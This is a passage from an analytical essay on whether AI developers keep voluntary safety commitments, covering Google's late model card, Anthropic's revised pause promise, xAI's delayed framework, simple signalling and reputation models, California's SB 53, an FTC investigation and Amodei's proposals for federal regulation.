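In March 2025, after the period studied, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. It published one about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

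The explanation depends on what counts as a release. People could already use the experimental version, so any dangerous ability would have mattered from the first day. But developers learn from early users, and a card written before their feedback might need correcting. The White House text included no deadline for publishing a report, the kind of gap that Wang and colleagues wanted governments to close.

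In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. By mid-2026, Google's reporting was among the better in the industry. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a B− for sharing information, the same grade as OpenAI, but found its model cards less detailed than those of the other two leaders.

The delay had little to do with ability. Google had the staff to write a model card, and it did so within weeks.

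### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic now says only that it will consider a pause, under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

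This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. An unconditional promise to pause is valuable because people then know what a company will do when stopping is expensive. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios described this as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments had built a lasting replacement. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, but only if several well-funded companies in different countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

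Anthropic changed the policy openly, so it did not exactly break its promise, but a customer who knows only the 2023 version would be wrong about what the company now promises. Stelling and colleagues noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment when companies revise their frameworks without listing and justifying the changes.

A weaker promise doesn't always mean worse conduct, because a company can hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. But customers can't count on a company to hold back if it hasn't promised to.

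### xAI's deadline

xAI, the company behind Grok, was one of the 16 that made the Seoul promises. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

xAI published only a draft by the time of the summit, and said that it would revise the draft within three months. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that month that most of the companies had failed to meet every part of the Seoul promise, including xAI, Meta and Mistral. That was a strict test, since a company failed it by missing any one part. The group warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they did not keep.

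xAI published a finished framework in August 2025, about six months after the summit and three months after its own second deadline. It's hard to find any public explanation from the company for the delay.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had still not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute found that neither company had published one by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

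xAI has now done what it said it would do, but the framework may have little effect. The institute's reviewers found that nobody had clear authority to make decisions under it, and that nothing connected a breach of its risk thresholds to whether xAI would release a model. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". An auditor who checked only whether the document existed would have given xAI full marks.

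### Comparing capability with conduct

Comparing different companies mixes the effects of capability with those of size, age and openness. Following the same companies over time avoids part of this problem. The institute had graded eight of the nine companies in its previous edition, published in winter 2025, and it described the following months as a turning point in what AI models could do. If better models came with better conduct, grades should have risen over that period. Only Meta's rose, while three companies' grades stayed the same and four fell, including OpenAI's.

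The institute had added two indicators in the meantime, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. Half a year is also a short time for a company to reform. Still, the comparison gives the accountant no reason to trust her developer's pledge more just because the new version of her assistant is better.

The results also differ between the parts of her pledge. The leading developers do best on candour, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. All three got a C+ for assessing risks, including testing, which was well ahead of the other companies. Reviewers credited them with documenting tests and working with outside testers. But almost no company had a fully independent review of its tests, and OpenAI said that outsiders had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company.

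The audits reveal very little about developers' security. The institute said it could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. This secrecy may be sensible, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief, but it can also leave outsiders unable to tell which developers have excellent security and which have poor security.

The promise to halt has the worst record. The four companies with the best grades are the four that weakened it, which fits the idea that the promise becomes harder to keep as a company gets closer to the lead. But this doesn't show that less capable developers would have kept such a promise, because four of the other five had never published a safety framework and so had no such promise to weaken.

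## How inflated trust changes the value of a voluntary commitment

Developers probably weakened their promises to halt because keeping them would have been so expensive. Cost also determines how much a customer can learn from hearing a promise, because any company, careful or not, will offer one that costs nothing to make or keep.

### Promises a careless company would avoid

A promise is evidence that a company is responsible only if responsible companies are more likely to make it than irresponsible ones. If every developer signs a declaration, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the accountant should be no more confident in the signatories. If 90% of responsible developers make a promise and only 30% of irresponsible ones do, the ratio is 3, and she would be right to raise her confidence from 30% to 56%, the same figure that the observer who admired the product reached without any such evidence.

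Irresponsible companies will avoid a promise if it burdens them more than it burdens responsible ones. The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree, so a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a promise to let independent auditors inspect its safety work and publish what they find. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 8 to a company. The audit costs a careful company 2 in staff time and a careless company 12, because the careless company must first do the work it has skipped. Either company could instead publish a general statement of good intentions, which costs nothing. Sceptical customers mostly ignore such statements, so the statement is worth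 only 1.

| Promise | Gain to a careful company | Gain to a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Published audit | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| General statement, sceptical customers | 1 | 1 |
| General statement, admiring customers | 8 | 8 |

When customers are sceptical, the careful company chooses the audit and the careless one chooses the statement, so customers can tell them apart. If customers admire both companies' products enough to believe the statement completely, the careful company also does better with the statement, and customers can no longer tell which company is careful. The careful company might still commission an audit to find its own mistakes, but it no longer needs one to be believed. Inflated trust can therefore make promises less informative even when the company making them is honest.

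The Paris Call of November 2026 contains both easy promises and more demanding ones. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise requires more work from signatories that don't already have a reliable way to stop an internal model.

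The promise about outside testing requires much less of developers. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows a little outside testing can keep that promise without changing anything. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. That would make developers easier to compare, but the text contains no deadline and no definition of which results are sensitive.

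The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies are careful. Mistral signed, although it had the lowest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index and had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Stanciuc reported that Google, which had the third-best grade, did not sign. Meta, the United States and China did not sign either. Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies, but Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

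### When a company keeps its word

Once a company has made a promise, it may find that breaking it would be cheaper. A simple model assumes that it cares only about what it stands to lose. The reputational penalty is the customers, staff, investment or goodwill a company loses when it is seen to break a promise. The company keeps the promise if

cost of keeping it < chance of exposure × reputational penalty

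Suppose a company has promised to run a test that costs 10. If it skips the test, there is a 50% chance that outsiders find out, and the penalty is then 30. The expected loss from skipping is 15, so the company runs the test. If people admire the product so much that they forgive 40% of the penalty, the expected loss falls to 9, so the company skips the test.

A good reply to this argument is that a trusted company has more to lose. Its customers and staff may have chosen it partly for its good name. If admiration raises the penalty from 30 to 39 and people then forgive 40% of it, the expected loss is 11.7 and the company runs the test after all.

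| Situation | Chance of exposure | Penalty before forgiveness | Share forgiven | Expected loss | Runs a test costing 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No admiration | 50% | 30 | 0% | 15.0 | Yes |
| Admirers forgive | 50% | 30 | 40% | 9.0 | No |
| Admirers forgive, but the company has more to lose | 50% | 39 | 40% | 11.7 | Yes |
| As above, but fewer people check | 40% | 39 | 40% | 9.4 | No |

Even in the third case, the company has less reason to keep its word than it would without admirers. It would skip a test costing 12 that it would have run when the expected loss was 15. At a forgiveness rate of 40%, admiration would have to raise the penalty by two-thirds, from 30 to 50, to do no harm. Whether admiration makes a promise more or less reliable therefore depends on quantities that nobody seems to have measured for AI developers.

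Evidence from other industries is mixed. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, separating performance from morality raised people's likelihood of staying customers after a scandal from 58.1 to 75.1 out of 100. If everyone would have given 100 without the scandal, this reasoning preserved about 40% of the support the company would otherwise have lost, and the share would be higher with a more realistic starting point. However, the researchers had given participants the reasoning. McDonnell and King's study of jury verdicts suggests the opposite effect, since admired companies that lost paid more than twice as much in punitive damages. But jurors have to decide on a punishment, while customers can keep their subscriptions by doing nothing.

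The model also suggests that reputation is more likely to make companies keep promises that cost little than promises that cost a lot. Publishing a model card or a safety framework costs a large developer little, and Google and xAI both eventually did so, after missing the date people expected. If halting development would cost a company 100, and it had a 50% chance of being caught breaking a promise to halt, it would keep that promise only if the penalty were above 200.

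Promises of candour have a different weakness because a company breaks them by hiding something, which makes it less likely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only 10%, a penalty of 30 gives an expected loss of 3, and the company will stay silent about any failure if admitting it would mean a loss of more than 3.

A company can also change a promise before having to keep it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The company probably loses less goodwill this way than by breaking the promise, since few customers read each new version of a safety policy.

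The model leaves out integrity. Some company leaders keep promises at a loss because they think they should, and the calculation above matters less for their companies. But the accountant doesn't know whether her developer is one of those companies, and she can use the model to see what she could expect if it isn't.

### How admirers change the penalty

A halo effect can raise the penalty for breaking a commitment, because a scandal may also make the product seem worse, and the company may lose sales as well as goodwill. But before a scandal, the halo may make people less likely to check whether the company is keeping its commitment, and more likely to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A halo is therefore most dangerous where a breach is hard to prove, as it usually is for commitments about internal testing and security.

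The more useful a product becomes, the more moral rationalization lowers the penalty for breaking a commitment. If most customers reason this way, each better model a developer releases could reduce the pressure to keep its promises, even though better models usually need more testing.

Moral decoupling mainly reduces the part of the penalty that comes from lost sales. Suppose lost sales account for 20 of the 30 points, and resignations, wary investors and general ill will account for the other 10. If customers condemn the breach but the company keeps 60% of the sales it would otherwise have lost, the penalty falls by 12 points to 18. This is the same 40% reduction as before, without anyone excusing the breach.

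The difference matters for politics because a customer who thinks the skipped test was harmless has no reason to want a law requiring it. A customer who thinks skipping it was wrong may keep her subscription, which gives the company no reason to behave better, but she may also vote for such a law, and that might improve the company's behavior.

A company also escapes part of the penalty when customers stay only because their employer chose the assistant or because they have built months of work around it.

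### What voluntary promises do well

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. California's governor signed the state's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Without voluntary commitments, developers would have had fewer public standards to meet during those two and a half years.

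A promise that many companies make can also become a norm. Before the Seoul summit in 2024, it was unremarkable for a developer to have no safety framework. Afterwards, METR and the Midas Project could publish the names of companies that had promised a framework and not produced one. Even a vague promise gave them a standard to measure companies against. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' audit could not have been done without the White House commitments.

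Lawmakers can draw on practices that companies have already tried. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those they had promised in Seoul. Some practices would be hard to design from outside a company, such as giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic did this before its chief executive proposed putting it into law, so legislators can ask how it worked.

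*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents an economic model of a company, a group of activists who can organise a boycott, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Without a regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists and harms the company. If there is a regulator, the company restrains itself to head off public rules, and the activists use boycotts to make those rules more likely.

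AI developers are closer to the second situation, since governments in Europe and North America have begun to regulate them. A voluntary promise may then help a company most by giving the government a reason to delay regulation.

### Promises that head off laws

The political economist Neil Malhotra describes how companies may do more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians conclude that stricter rules are unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019). Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices fall sharply, and these may have made a government tax less likely.

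*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the idea on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might demand environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped reach the activists. The researchers told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, varied what the programmes involved, and asked about support for government regulation.

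Relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter rules among voters, officials and activists. The effect on officials and activists is more surprising, because they know more about the subject than voters do and have more reason to be suspicious. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

People aren't necessarily wrong to react this way, since a law has less left to do if companies have already dealt with part of the problem. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article on corporate practices and support for legislation, notes that replacing public rules with private ones can save money. But the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, it adds, and they depend on the initiative being genuine rather than greenwashing, which means making misleading claims about environmental practices.

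Inflated trust makes it harder for voters to tell whether a voluntary programme will cover the wait for a law or take the law's place. Suppose a law would prevent 90 units of harm a year but takes two years to pass, while a voluntary programme starts at once and prevents 40 a year. Over ten years, the law alone prevents 720 units. If the programme covers the first two years and the law then replaces it, the total is 800, so the programme is worth having.

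But if the programme also persuades voters to wait, each extra year without the law adds 50 units. If the delay lasts longer than about 19 months, the programme does more harm than good. If voters trust the companies too much and think the programme prevents 80 units a year, they would conclude that ten years of the programme with no law (800 units) is better than the law alone (720). The programme would really prevent only 400 units in that time.

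This figure depends on the law working well. If a hurried law prevented only 30 units a year, the voluntary programme would be better than the law, and persuading voters to wait would do no harm.

No comparable experiment on AI developers' promises seems to have been published. The effect may be smaller for AI because most Americans already distrust AI companies, and few think the companies propose regulations mainly to protect the public. Google and Meta are also absent from the Paris Call, and Malhotra and colleagues found that partial participation was less persuasive. But people know less about AI safety than about pollution they can see or smell, so they may find it harder to judge whether a promise is adequate.

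A researcher could adapt the environmental experiment by first having participants use either a strong or a weak AI model. Participants would then read that no developers, some developers or all developers had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and say whether they supported a law requiring independent tests. If the promises reduced support more among people who had used the strong model, this would show that a good product makes voluntary commitments more politically valuable to companies than their content justifies.

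We can't tell from the history of AI regulation whether voluntary commitments delay or weaken laws. California passed a law after companies made the White House commitments, but nobody knows whether it would have passed one sooner, or a stricter one, if the companies had promised nothing.

### Penalties that admirers can't forgive

Customers' opinions matter less if someone else can punish a broken promise. With a legal penalty, the model becomes

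cost of keeping it < chance of exposure × (reputational penalty after forgiveness + legal penalty)

In the example where admirers forgave 40%, the remaining penalty was 18 and the company skipped a test costing 10. A fine of 3 would raise the expected loss to 10.5, so the company would run the test. Outside testers could have the same effect without a fine if they raised the chance of exposure from 50% to 60%, which would bring the expected loss to 10.8.

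Outside testing works only if exposure still carries a large enough penalty. If admirers forgave 70% of the penalty, only 9 would remain, and the company would skip the test even if everyone was certain to find out. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar objection to an essay by Dario Amodei in September 2026. Amodei had compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

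METR can still publish what it finds, which matters to anyone whose opinion of Anthropic isn't already fixed. But Karpf is right that a monitor with no power to punish relies on other people to care. Evaluators' independence is also in doubt when the developer chooses them and can end the arrangement. Arthur Andersen had excellent access to Enron, but Enron paid it millions of dollars, which gave it a reason not to upset the company.

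### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to turning developers' promises into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

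The company must then follow that framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Other parts of the law affect the chance of exposure. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, which would make a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro harder. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious risks. This protection could matter more than any of the required documents, since Volkswagen's deception came out after an employee disobeyed instructions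 and spoke to regulators.

A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This requirement addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework.

The law's largest weakness is that each company writes the framework it must obey. A developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less, and if its framework says only that it "may consider" a pause, it can comply without pausing. Because the law punishes broken promises, it could encourage companies to make vaguer ones. It limits this by listing topics that every framework must cover, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk for all companies.

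The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. That might be enough to get a report published on time, but it would hardly influence a decision to halt a model worth billions, though a lawsuit by the attorney general could also damage a company's reputation. The law does not require an independent audit, and it lets developers withhold details to protect trade secrets or security.

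Congress may replace state rules before anyone learns how well they work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a federal draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

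That exchange might be a good one for checking developers' promises, because regular audits would reveal things that a company's own report leaves out. Much would depend on who chose the auditors and what happened after a bad result. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release.

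### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission can act on some false promises under existing law, which lets it stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It used that power against Volkswagen's "clean diesel" advertisements. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

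A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But it can require the company to hand over internal records that no customer or academic auditor will see. Investigators can then compare a published claim with the emails and test results behind it. This is how the public eventually learned what Volkswagen's supervisors had known.

Consumer protection law addresses some of the accountant's concerns better than others. If a developer says it tested a model for dangerous abilities but did not, the statement was false when the company made it. A promise to halt development is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and changed its mind later. Vague claims of good purpose are even harder to challenge.

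The company might argue that nobody bought the product because of its safety pledge. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive only if it is likely to affect customers' choices, but the commission presumes that an express claim does. The company may therefore still be liable even if customers judge its morality separately from its product's performance and keep buying.

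Enforcement of this kind also has drawbacks. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the investigation might bring significant expense and changes to how it designs its models. A company that says nothing about safety makes no claim that could prove deceptive, so a cautious company may respond to an investigation by publishing less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring some disclosure. The commission also chooses whom to investigate, and its priorities can change with its leadership, so companies can't easily predict how likely they are to be investigated.

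### Amodei's proposals

At the end of November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for a federal law on the most advanced developers. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back"; a voluntary commitment covers only developers that are willing.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and auditing, and accept evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. The fourth principle is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with little human involvement. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The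 fifth principle concerns the general pace of development. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

Evaluators inside a company could make it much more likely that a broken promise is exposed, especially a promise about internal models, which customers never see. A power to block training would matter even more for the promise to halt, because the decision would no longer depend on a company weighing a huge cost against an uncertain loss of goodwill. Each company would also lose less by stopping, because the same rule would apply to its competitors.

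Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Anthropic had already adopted some of the proposed measures voluntarily and that the proposals had been received coolly elsewhere. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. The objection has some force, because rules that Anthropic already follows would add little to its own burden and could burden a rival that doesn't follow them. Still, a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it, and a limit on the fastest developers would also bind Anthropic, which is one of the leaders.

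Karpf objects that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned. He points out that Amodei was worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. A delay would have been a costly signal. But listing also helps anyone trying to judge Anthropic's promises, because a public company can be liable to investors for materially false statements, including those about safety.

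Mowshowitz, who closely follows AI safety, was frustrated for a different reason. He thought Amodei had asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If even competent and honest developers can't make a sufficiently advanced model safe, enforcing their promises would not be enough.

The accountant might take the essay as evidence that Anthropic is responsible. That evidence is stronger if the proposals would burden the company and Congress is likely to adopt them. A company risks little by calling for a law that is unlikely to pass, even if the law itself would be a heavy burden. The measures Anthropic adopted without waiting for Congress are better evidence, provided that outsiders can check them.
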